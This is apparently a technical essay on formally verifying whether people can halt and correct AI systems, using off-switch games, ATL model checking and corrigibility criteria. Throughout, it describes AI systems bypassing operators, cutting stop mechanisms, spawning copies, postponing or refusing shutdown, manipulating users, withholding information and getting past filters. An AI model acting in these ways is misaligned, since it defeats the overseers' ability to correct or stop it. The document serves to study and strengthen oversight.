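The basic off-switch result is that an AI with the human's own goal never loses by deferring to a rational human. This result assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows, so it doesn't show that a shared goal makes up for what the human can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption.

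The state is random, and the human and the AI each receive a private observation of it. They then have the same choices as in the basic game. Both know the rules and receive the same payoff.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has written code that is compatible with only one version, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

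| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Running the code on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so the human stops it. Running it on version 2.0 is worth 2, so the human allows it. The average payoff is 1.

The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits for the human only with modern code. The human still stops modern code on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best possible. The AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, and both benefit.

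Communication can fix this example. If the AI first tells the human which kind of code it has written, the human can allow exactly the two good combinations. The average payoff rises to 2, and the AI can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always waits. The same is true if its observation adds nothing to what the human already knows. If instead the human has nothing to add, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never waits.

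It would be natural to conclude that any step towards a better-informed human makes the AI defer more. It doesn't. In a variant with three equally likely versions, the code works either on 1.0 and 2.0 or on 1.1 and 2.0:

| | Code for 1.0 and 2.0 | Code for 1.1 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

In this example, the AI waits for the human less often when the human sees more of the version number. If the human sees only the first digit, the best arrangement is for the AI always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the whole number, the AI should run the first kind of code at once and wait only with the second, and the average payoff is 4/3.

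This is because waiting also acts as a message. A human who knows the AI's policy can infer from a request that the code is of the second kind. With the full version number, the human can then identify the one disastrous combination, and everything else can run. Giving the AI more possible messages can also make it defer less, as long as there are still too few to convey everything it has seen.

If the human doesn't draw such inferences and judges each request only by what the screen shows, giving the human more information can lower the shared payoff. An AI pursuing that payoff may then have a reason to keep the human less informed.

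All of this assumes a single round, identical payoffs and human feedback that doesn't reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also caution that the shared payoff may not capture everything the human wants, in which case the optimal arrangement may be undesirable. Still, the examples refute the idea that a shared goal guarantees deference. A designer who relies on deference should probably start with a channel wide enough to carry the AI's whole observation.

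### Memory

In ATL, memory can add to a player's abilities when the player can't tell some states apart, but it adds nothing when the player sees the full state. Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with a shell game in which the guesser sees a ball go under the left or the right shell before the shells close. The two positions look the same once the shells are closed, so the guesser can be sure of winning only by remembering where the ball went.

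An operator who saw the stop code on a setup screen is in the same position as the guesser in the shell game. Under ATL's standard semantics, whenever the checker reaches a new ability operator in a formula, it starts again from the current state, as if the player had seen nothing before. Oddly, this makes it true at the start of the game both that the guesser can win whatever the shuffler does and that the shuffler can bring about a state in which the guesser is unable to win.

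This matters for the standing ability to halt, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted, which has one ability operator inside another. When the checker evaluates ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted after the setup screen disappears, it treats the human operator as having forgotten the code, so the formula is false even if the operator remembers it. Bulling and colleagues fix this by evaluating formulas on whole histories instead of single states, which makes checking harder in the cases where it was possible before.

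With both memory and partial sight, checking is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every finite model and every formula. Alur and colleagues announced this, citing an unpublished result by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied a written proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

The proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, into a finite game. Players 1 and 2 form a team against player 3, and the formula is ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok. The construction works as follows:

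1. At any given time, many histories are possible, depending on what player 3 has done. Each history stands for one cell of the program's tape or for a gap between cells.
2. Neighbouring histories look alike either to player 1 or to player 2, and a player has to make the same move in histories that look alike.
3. The right move for one cell therefore fixes a move for the gap next to it, which fixes a move for the next cell. In this way, the position of the program's read/write head passes along the tape.
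4. Any move that misrepresents the program leads to an error state, where "ok" is false. If the program halts, the team has no correct move left.

The team can keep "ok" true forever if and only if the program never halts. A checker for this formula would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The game has finitely many states, but its histories grow without limit, so they can represent a tape that does too.

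No single program can decide in every case whether a team of operators can halt an AI system, but each finite model has a definite answer, and there are often easy ways to find it. If the team would fail even if it could see everything, it also fails when it sees less. If a uniform strategy without memory works, the team has the ability. If the requirement has a deadline of k steps, only finitely many histories matter, so a checker can in principle try every strategy.

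The result also requires a team whose members see different things. For a single player, Alur and colleagues show that an algorithm exists, although it takes exponential time in the worst case. For teams with memory, *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) reviews and extends the list of solvable cases. These include teams whose members all have the same information, and models in which the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. So a team is easier to verify when a supervisor sees everything on a junior operator's screen, and more, than when two operators each see something the other doesn't.

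### Strategies simple enough for people

A uniform strategy can still be useless to a person. Suppose a system can fail in 100 ways, each with its own clearly labelled stop code. The operator can see which failure has occurred, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is true, but the strategy that makes it true is a table with 100 entries.

*Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2017) adds a limit on the complexity of strategies to the ability operator. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩^≤k F halted means that h has a strategy of size at most k that guarantees a halt. A strategy here is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The player follows the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule is always "otherwise, do nothing". The size is the total number of symbols in the conditions.

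Their example is a customer at a ticket machine:

1. If ¬ticket ∧ ¬selected, select.
2. If ¬ticket ∧ selected, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The conditions have 5, 4 and 1 symbols, so the size is 10. In the system with 100 stop codes, the list needs 101 rules, one for each code plus the final one. Each condition has at least one symbol, so the list's size is at least 101 and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩^≤10 F halted is false.

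The measure is crude because it ignores training and checklists. An operator with a printed card could handle 100 codes, though slowly. The measure also leaves out whether the operator can see the facts that the conditions mention. For example, "If there is danger, press" is about as short as a strategy can be, but an operator who can't see the danger can't use it.

For a fixed k and strategies without memory, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model. But the proof bounds the number of rule lists by roughly the number of propositions to the power k². With 10 propositions and k = 5, that bound is 10²⁵, so polynomial time does not guarantee that checking is practical. If k is part of the input, checking a formula with one ability operator is NP-complete. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) describes an implementation in VITAMIN, a model-checking tool for multi-agent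 systems.

*When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by adding action costs and degrees of truth. Each action's cost comes out of the player's budget b, which never refills. Propositions have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so a goal such as "keep a safe distance" can be partly met. The truth degree of an ability formula is the highest degree to which the coalition can guarantee the goal with a strategy of size at most k and cost at most b.

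Adding budgets and degrees barely changes the complexity. When k and b are fixed, checking takes polynomial time for strategies without memory. When both are part of the input, checking a formula with a single ability operator is NP-complete, and the general problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time using a solver for NP problems. For strategies with memory, checking needs at most polynomial space.

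In the test case, a drone has to carry an object to a rescue zone while a hostile drone pursues it. Moving right uses 3 units of battery, ascending uses 2 and idling uses 1. With a budget of 5 units, the carrier can move right once and ascend once. It has one rule for each of these two moves and chooses between them based on whether the pursuer is within a distance of 0.5.

In nearly 1,000 trials with a size limit of up to 5, the tool's results also agreed with those of an existing checker for fuzzy ATL. These trials compare one program with another, so they are evidence that the software is correct but provide little evidence about what people can do. For human oversight, the budget is perhaps the more useful idea, because it could represent the attention that an operator has for one shift. It suits a shift better than a permanent duty, because if every check uses some of the budget and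 the budget never refills, no strategy can keep checking forever.

### A hundred actions before the first response

Even a simple strategy takes time to carry out. If an AI takes 50 actions a second and a person needs two seconds to respond to an alarm, the AI will have taken 100 actions before the person's first move.

The stop-line model does not show this, because both players make one move at each step. If a step lasts as long as one AI action, the operator in the model responds within 20 milliseconds. If a step lasts two seconds, the AI's single move covers 100 actions, and the model omits the states between them, including any in which the AI does harm.

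Ordinary ATL can represent the delay if we let each step last 20 milliseconds and make "press" available only after the operator has spent 100 steps responding. A press then halts the system 101 steps after the alarm. When the alarm sounds, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤101 halted is true and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F≤100 halted is false. If the AI can do harm within 100 actions, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(¬harm U halted) is also false. This encoding needs a counter, which can split each running state into 101 states.

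Timed logics avoid the counter. Arias, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic*, give each player clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can have a condition on the clocks and can reset them. With 20 milliseconds as the unit, the alarm resets the operator's clock x, and pressing requires x ≥ 100. The formula

⟨⟨h⟩⟩∀(¬harm U_[0,150] halted)

then sets a deadline of three seconds for a halt with no harm before it. The logic also allows several path claims after one ability operator. The earlier demand for a single human rule that gives both control and usefulness becomes ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(∀G¬severed ∧ ∃G¬halted).

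A simpler kind of timed model gives each transition a duration in whole units. In the version that Arias and colleagues define, all players share the duration of a joint move. If "respond to the alarm" is one move lasting two seconds, the AI's simultaneous move also lasts two seconds, and the model again leaves out the AI's 100 actions. To include them, the modeller has to split the human's response into short waiting moves.

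Arias and colleagues also collect what is known about the cost of checking, measured by the size of the model:

| | Full sight, no memory | Full sight, memory | Partial sight, no memory | Partial sight, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | polynomial time | polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ | undecidable |
| ATL with whole-number durations | polynomial time | polynomial time | between Δ₂ᵖ and polynomial space | undecidable |
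| Their logic with continuous clocks | polynomial space | undecidable | polynomial space | undecidable |

With continuous clocks, the general problem is undecidable when strategies can use memory, even if the players see everything. Arias and colleagues therefore recommend strategies without memory for practical use.

Delaying an AI's irreversible actions can restore the human's ability to stop them. If these actions take effect only three seconds after an alarm, the operator can halt the system first. The AI's other actions don't need to be delayed and can run at full speed. This works only if the AI can't skip the alarm or the delay.

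An operator with two seconds may be able to press a button but can rarely work out what went wrong. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) models games in which thinking uses up a player's clock and the available moves depend on how much the player has prepared. A model of oversight could likewise make "halt" available at once and "install the right correction" available only after the operator has read the logs. In the paper's model, the physical position stays fixed while a player thinks, but an AI system may keep acting while the operator does. If reading the logs takes a minute, the AI takes 3,000 actions in that time.

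A person's speed also limits what they can override. Someone who needs two seconds for each decision can judge 30 actions a minute, which is 1% of the 3,000 this AI takes. If every action needs the person's approval, they can still block everything by doing nothing, but they can tell good actions from bad ones only among the 1% they have time to judge.

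## Building the game model of a real AI system

A model checker proves that a formula is true of a model. A proof that people can halt the AI system applies to the actual system only if the model matches it well enough. The checker can't test the match, because the modeller supplies everything it works with: the states, their labels and each player's moves.

### What counts as halted

The stop-line model has one running process, so "halted" clearly means that this process has stopped. A real AI agent can often start other programs, including copies of itself, and leave jobs running on outside services. "Halted" could then mean that one process has stopped, that every copy and subagent has stopped, or that nothing the system started still has effects.

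Suppose an agent can start one copy of itself, and the operator's button stops only the original process.

| State | Human's move | AI's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| original only | press | work | off |
| original only | press | start a copy | copy only |
| original only | wait | work | original only |
| original only | wait | start a copy | both running |
| both running | press | any | copy only |
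| both running | wait | any | both running |
| copy only | any | any | copy only |
| off | any | any | off |

If "halted" means that the original process has stopped, it is true in *copy only* and *off*. Pressing always leads to one of these states, so even the strict requirement ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted is true.

If "halted" means that nothing is running, it is true only in *off*. The human can't force the system into *off* from *original only*, because the AI may start a copy in the same step as the button press. No move leads from the other two running states to *off*. So even the weaker formula ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false at the start, although the system and the button have not changed.

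A button that stops one process at a time doesn't help much, since an agent that starts a new copy for each one the operator stops will always have a copy running. A better button stops every process under the agent's account, including any that starts in the same step. The modeller then has to ask whether the agent can start a copy under another account or on another machine.

A concurrent game structure has a fixed, finite set of players and states, so the modeller must set a maximum number of copies of the AI system in advance. Recording separately whether each of 20 possible copies is running requires about a million combinations, but if the copies are interchangeable, the model only needs a counter from 0 to 20 for how many are running.

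If "halted" is defined in terms of effects, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted can be true even when the operator can't prevent those effects. Suppose the agent has ordered a bank transfer for tomorrow and the operator can't cancel it. The operator can still stop the agent and wait. Once the money has gone, nothing is pending, so the system counts as halted and the formula is true. The until formula from earlier, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩(¬harm U halted), is false here if the transfer counts as harm.

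Each of the three meanings should probably have its own name and requirement. An operator might need to stop the main process at the next step, stop all copies within a few steps, and prevent harm until every pending job has ended or been cancelled.

### Which moves each player has

An ability proved for the human in the model also holds in the real system if the model includes every move the AI really has and no move the human lacks. Adding AI moves or leaving out human moves makes a guarantee harder to prove, so those errors can only make the model understate the human's control.

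In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, turned this idea into an exact condition called alternating simulation. It compares two systems by means of a game between a challenger and a defender. To compare a model with a real system from the human's side, they play rounds of four steps:

1. The challenger picks a move for the human in the model.
2. The defender picks a move for the human in the real system.
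3. The challenger picks what the AI does in the real system, which determines its next state.
4. The defender picks what the AI does in the model, and the model's next state must have the same labels as the real one.

If the defender can keep playing forever, every human strategy in the model has a counterpart in the real system. Alur and colleagues prove that each path the counterpart allows has the same labels, step by step, as some path the original strategy allows. So if every path the original strategy allows in the model leads to a halt, every path its counterpart allows in the real system does too.

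The condition fails in the following example. An operator stops an agent with a command that looks up the agent's process number in a file. The modeller gives the agent a single move, "work", which covers reading and writing files, and doesn't notice that the agent can overwrite this file. The model is therefore the stop-line model without "cut", while the real system has "cut". The standing ability to halt and control while running are both true in the model but false in the real system.

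The simulation game finds the mistake in two rounds, starting from *linked* on both sides:

- The challenger makes the human wait in the model. The defender has to make the human wait in the real system too, since pressing would halt it while the model runs on. The challenger then makes the real AI cut the line. The real system is now *severed* and the model is still *linked*, but neither has halted, so the labels match.
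- The challenger makes the human press in the model, which can only lead to *off*. In the real system the line is cut and the AI can keep working, so nothing the human does guarantees a halt. The defender has lost.

The labels still match after the first round, so an engineer who compared the model with the real system for only one step would find nothing wrong.

The opposite mistake is to include "cut" when the agent has no way to write to the file. That makes the formula false for a system the operator can halt, and someone has to spend time finding the error. Giving the operator a move they don't have is as dangerous as leaving out one the AI has. If the model lets the operator revoke the agent's credentials in one step but this actually takes an hour, the proof relies on a strategy that nobody can carry out.

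Verifying the standing ability to halt, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted, takes more than the comparison from the human's side, because ∀G covers every state the real system can reach, including those that result from the human's own mistakes. Suppose real operators can disable the stop mechanism for maintenance and the model omits this move. The human's strategies still carry over to the real system, because no strategy has to use the omitted move. But the real system can reach a state with no working stop mechanism, which is missing from the model. For the standing ability, the model must therefore include all of the human's real moves and no others, though it can still include AI moves that the real AI lacks.

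For finite systems, a program can check alternating simulation in polynomial time. Nobody has a complete transition table for a real server running an agent, so an engineer would instead compare a simple model with a more detailed one, perhaps generated from configuration files. Engineers would still have to judge whether the detailed model is right. Alternating simulation also matches steps one to one, so it can't by itself justify a model in which one step stands for a hundred AI actions.

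Watching the system doesn't show who controls what either. Alur and colleagues describe a system with two variables, both false at first, and two processes, each of which may change one variable to true. In a variant, one of the processes sets both variables as long as both are false. The two systems allow exactly the same sequences of states, but that process can force more in the variant. Likewise, a log that shows a system sometimes halting and sometimes running on doesn't show whether the operator or the AI determined which happened.

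### A neural network that may output anything

A language model produces text, a surrounding program turns some of that text into tool calls, and the machine's permissions and network connections determine what those calls can do. The modeller can therefore take the AI's moves from this interface and assume that the neural network may output anything. This makes it unnecessary to list what the neural network will output in every situation, which nobody can do for a large one.

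*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a 2026 system called AgentVerify that works this way. It places the language model inside a finite-state machine as a component that may give any answer, then checks rules about memory, tool use and human approval. The survey lists AgentVerify among studies with a high risk of bias, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence of how well the method works.

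A proof of this kind doesn't depend on the network's training, so it still holds if the developer retrains or replaces the network, as long as the interface stays the same. It also covers an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because a hijacked agent still has only its own tools.

However, the guarantee holds only if something enforces the interface. The tools listed in an agent's documentation may not accurately reflect what it can do. An agent with a tool for running tests can write the tests itself, so its moves include whatever that code can do with the account's permissions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that AI agents in 2026 acted outside the boundaries their developer had assumed.

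One way to build the move list is to work backwards from the stop mechanism. For every file, process, credential and network route that the mechanism needs, the modeller checks whether the agent has, or could obtain, a permission that would let it change that item. If so, the model needs a move like "cut". Actions that leave the mechanism intact can all be merged into "work" if they don't differ in anything else the formula mentions. This keeps the model small even if the agent can take millions of actions.

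A filter that blocks actions it recognises as dangerous gives much weaker grounds for deleting a move from the game model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study in which a filter blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of two language models doing customer-service tasks. In most settings the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they got stuck and never finished. When the filter blocked one route, they tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past identity checks. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

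The same warning follows from the game model without any experiment. A worst-case opponent needs only one dangerous move, so if a ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ formula was false because the opponent could cut the stop line, it is still false after a filter blocks 94 out of 100 ways to do so.

Treating the network as arbitrary also makes it impossible to prove that the AI will do its job, since an arbitrary network might do nothing. The earlier requirement combines control and usefulness. The control part can be proved from the interface alone, but only testing can show whether the actual network is useful.

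### What current tools can check

Researchers on language-model agents have rarely used ATL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews 38 studies, two of which verify multi-agent systems. One merges several manufacturing robots into a single automaton and checks it with linear-time logic. The other, AgentVerify, uses branching-time logic. Neither uses ATL, ATL* or any other way of reasoning about what one side can force. They can therefore show that a bad state is unreachable, but not that an operator can force a halt against opposition.

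Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, know of no work that connects such verification to the protocols language-model agents use for negotiating. They instead check each message against the protocol's rules before it reaches the other agent. This lighter method is practical for a live system, but it doesn't verify all the states the system could reach.

Even simple checks find problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that 55% of the 18 agent workflows checked with a tool called AgentProof failed a policy on human gates, the points where a person has to approve before work continues. AgentProof checks workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it needs the whole workflow in advance, and many agents make up their plans as they go.

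Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present a tool that checks the stronger formulas, covering full ATL*. It has one version for infinite paths and a faster one for systems that stop after finitely many steps. The faster version checked a counter with over three million states in under an hour and a half. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts about an agent's permissions and processes has about a million states, so it would be within this range if the formula were short. Long formulas are a problem because the programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources when conditions were nested 19 deep.

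The version for infinite paths is much slower, but it suits requirements that have to hold forever. It took 21 seconds for a scheduler with six processes and 257 states, while an existing tool for one-goal strategy logic took almost 17 hours.

Their most realistic test resembles an oversight problem. Two automated defenders with a common budget protect five servers from an attacker, and the tool finds the smallest budget with which they can guarantee that the attack has failed after ten steps. The answer is 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on which rule the modeller chooses for turning warning signs into a level of suspicion, so this choice can raise the required budget by up to 40%.

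The tool assumes that every player sees the full state, because checking ATL* for players with memory and partial sight is undecidable in general. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli imitate partial sight by letting the level of suspicion determine which defensive moves are available. This stops a defender from reacting strongly to an attack nobody has noticed. But the defender's strategy can still use the full state to choose among the available moves, so a proved defence may rely on information that real defenders wouldn't have.

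Language models can help with the checking itself. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose short, rule-based strategies of the kind people could follow, and the model checker VITAMIN to accept or reject each one. This avoids listing every possible strategy. The pipeline gave the right outcome in 92% of cases and handled models with up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents. An accepted strategy is verified for the formal model, but a strategy may still exist when the language model finds none.

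Letting a language model write the formal model is riskier. In a test that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output followed the language's rules in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may well do better, but a model checker will still accept a well-formed description of the wrong system.

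### Why a compliance rate is not an ability

Most evidence about deployed systems comes from tests of how often an AI stops when someone asks it to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off, inserts a request to shut down and tests how a language model responds.

The experiment ran seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded conversations with developers (SWE-chat). Six versions of the request and ten places to insert it gave 63,000 tests in total. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or keep working. It could also ask for a signature check to find out whether the request came from its operator.

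Across all seven models, the failure rate was 0.8% for the software bugs, 1.4% for the developer conversations and 3.6% for the command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Four of the seven models never failed on SWE-chat.

On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the signature, so doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain all of them. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

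The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In a smaller set of tests without signatures, Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero.

In all these tests, a "stop" is the model's own reply. If the operator has no other way to stop the system, ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted is false for all seven models, including those that never failed, because each could postpone or refuse every time. If the operator also has a command that kills the agent's process, and the agent can't interfere with it, the formula is true for all seven, including Qwen, when "halted" means that this process has stopped. The compliance rates are the same in both cases because they measure how often the AI chooses to stop, while the formula depends on the choices it has.

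More tests would not close this gap. Four models each passed all 3,000 of their SWE-chat tests. If the tests were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. They aren't independent, because each session is used for 60 tests, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than 0.1%. All of the tests also interrupt ordinary programming work, while the formula covers any rare situation that would make a model refuse.

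A high compliance rate can be a bad sign, because a model that obeys genuine shutdown requests may also obey fake ones. Biyani and colleagues also planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during tasks, this time without a signature check. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones, while Qwen stopped for none. An operator who wants control while the system is running must be able to keep it going as well as stop it, so the game model needs another player to represent anyone who can write to a file that the agent reads.

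Compliance rates matter most when asking is the only way to stop a system. A model that postpones a shutdown to submit its work first may well do so again when asked a second time. If Qwen ignores 11.7% of requests, two in a row may therefore fail more often than the 1.4% of the time expected if the failures were independent.

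## Whether people will use the ability, and what it costs them

A command that kills an agent's process is useful only if somebody gives it, and we can't infer from an ability formula whether anybody will. An AI system can influence the operator's decision without tampering with the stop mechanism. It can persuade the operator to carry on, hide evidence of a problem, or arrange things so that halting it would cause harm.

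### Two systems that satisfy the same formulas

Suppose an AI system sends its operator one message at each step. The message is either an accurate report of the risks or a plea to carry on that exploits the operator's particular weaknesses.

| State | Human's move | AI's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | press | report or plead | off |
| running | wait | report or plead | running |
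| off | any | any | off |

One AI system always reports and another always pleads. Both have the same moves with the same results, so a single game structure describes them and they satisfy the same formulas. The human can halt either one at the next step, and control while running is true of both.

Suppose both systems are doing something the operator would want to stop, and the operator presses after 90% of reports and 10% of pleas. Within three steps, the operator halts the honest system with probability 99.9% and the manipulative one with probability 27.1%.

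If we hold each AI to its policy by deleting "plead" from one model and "report" from the other, pressing still leads to *off* and waiting to *running*, so even strategy logic can't distinguish the two models. A modeller could add a proposition that is true after a plea and use it to forbid all pleas, but somebody would first have to decide which messages count as pleas.

We could also fix the human's policy. If the operator always presses the button after a report and never after a plea, we can delete the operator's other moves, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬halted becomes true because the AI can keep itself running by pleading. This result is useful, but it relies on a prediction about a person and is only as reliable as the psychology behind that prediction.

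Formulas handle missing information better than they handle persuasion. The earlier requirement to halt a system exactly when it is dangerous is not met if the operator can't see the danger. But it doesn't account for an operator who sees the danger, has a strategy that would work, and has been talked out of using it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* adds probabilities and a utility U for the human. The AI first does something that may influence the human. The human then makes a request H, where H = 0 means "shut down". The AI responds, and S = 0 means that it and any subagents have shut down. U = 0 is neutral.

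The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot can manipulate a user's decision to leave, and it can ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the conversation or not, and a wanted conversation is worth 1, an unwanted one −1 and no conversation 0. A chatbot that obeys and doesn't manipulate then has an expected utility of 1/2.

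Three conditions define what *Human Control* calls shutdown instructability:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If something sets the request to "shut down", the AI shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than shutdown, given what the human has observed. The AI's policy must ensure this with probability 1.
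- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting down is at least 0.

Because of the "do", the first condition also covers requests the human would never make. A chatbot so charming that nobody ever asks it to stop has not disobeyed, but it is obedient in this sense only if it would stop if someone asked.

Obedience is the condition that resembles an ability property, because the human has a move, requesting a shutdown, that leads to one. Since every variable has finitely many values, "with probability 1" means "in every case that can occur". Unlike ATL, obedience considers only the AI's actual policy. If every policy available to the AI were obedient, requesting a shutdown would be a winning strategy, and ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted would be true.

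Vigilance and caution have no such translation. Vigilance specifies what the human does, not what the human could do, depending on how two expected utilities compare. Caution is a statement about an expected utility.

Vigilance is also a weaker condition than the word suggests. A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant, because the definition allows needless requests, and a human who knows very little can be vigilant too. Suppose running a system is worth 1 in 90% of cases and −5 in the other 10%, stopping it is worth 0, and the AI hides which case it is. Running the system is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so an uninformed operator who lets it run counts as vigilant. An informed operator would stop it in the bad cases and get 0.9 on average. The vigilance condition can therefore hold even when the AI withholds information and leaves the operator worse off.

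Together the three conditions guarantee that the AI's policy is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof has three steps:

1. After any observation that makes shutdown the better option, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient AI shuts down, so the human gets the utility of a shutdown.
2. After any other observation, what happens is at least as good in expectation as a shutdown.
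3. On average, then, the policy does at least as well as shutting down, which by caution is worth at least 0.

### When people change their minds

Another chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. So it talks to the users who want to talk and leaves the others alone. The expected utility is again 1/2. But if a user comes to care only about being obeyed, *Human Control* calculates that this policy is worth −1, while shutting down is worth 0.

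This chatbot fails non-obstruction, a test of whether an AI would still serve people who wanted something else. The test uses a list of possible changes in the human's utility function, each with a matching change in how the human behaves. A policy is non-obstructive if it does at least as well as shutdown after every change on the list.

A change is vigilance-preserving if the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before. *Human Control* proves that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every vigilance-preserving change.

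One direction follows from the first two steps of the proof above. For the other, suppose the AI would ignore a request in one situation out of 10,000. Imagine a human who makes the request in exactly that situation and loses a million units of utility if ignored. This lowers the expected utility by 100, and a large enough loss would make shutdown better. Lapses in vigilance lead to the same result if we attach a large loss to continuing in the cases where shutdown was already the better choice.

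This is why the definitions require probability 1, since any weaker standard fails some possible human. This requirement also makes them very hard to meet. *Human Control* proposes an algorithm that maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions, but notes that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could build a system to maximise it directly. The conditions are probably more useful as a target for other methods, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of the operator.

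### Too costly to halt

The theorem leaves out caution, so an AI can be non-obstructive by making itself indispensable.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its staff. At first, running the system is worth 1 and halting it is worth 0, because the wards can go back to a paper rota. Over the next year the AI takes over the staff records and lets the paper rota lapse, so halting it would now be worth −10. Then the service gets worse, until running the system is worth −2. A vigilant manager still doesn't halt it, since −2 is better than −10. The AI counts as non-obstructive because it would obey a request to halt and outperforms shutdown. ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X halted has also been true the whole time, and caution is the only property that fails.

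Nobody has to intend this. The hospital might have stopped maintaining the rota by itself, to save money.

An ability formula can detect the problem if it includes what the human loses by halting. An earlier requirement was that the human can reach a halt with no harm on the way and none possible afterwards. It is false for this hospital if "harm" covers understaffed wards. But the modeller has to decide how much understaffing counts as harm, and the formula stays true while the understaffing caused by halting grows towards that threshold. Caution measures the loss directly, though only on average. If halting is worth 1 in 95% of cases and −10 in the rest, the average is 0.45 and the AI counts as cautious, even though in 5% of cases the manager can't halt it without a large loss.

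### The four corrigibility criteria

The four criteria of Soares and colleagues mix abilities with other kinds of requirement.

A corrigible agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. Toleration's natural counterparts are two abilities, ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted for turning the system off and ∀G⟨⟨h⟩⟩F⟨⟨h⟩⟩G goal_i for altering its goal. Both are stronger than toleration, because an AI could tolerate an attempt that failed for some other reason. Assistance concerns what the AI does, so it is a plain temporal property, such as ∀G(requested → ∀F assisted).

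A temporal formula such as ∀G(reported safe → safe) can forbid one kind of false report, but it doesn't capture the whole ban on attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers. An AI can also mislead with true statements. And whether a message is an attempt to deceive depends on its purpose, which may differ between two systems that send the same message. The three conditions in *Human Control* don't rule out manipulation either. An AI that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could satisfy all three, because a vigilant human would judge that the good outweighs the bad.

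The agent should also tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers. That is a plain temporal property:

∀G(broken → ∀F(repaired ∨ notified)).

In the stop-line model, with *severed* as the broken state and no way to notify anyone, the formula is false because the AI may keep working forever. It becomes true if we require the AI to follow a policy of reconnecting. A tendency to repair is weaker than such a policy, and stating it precisely requires probabilities.

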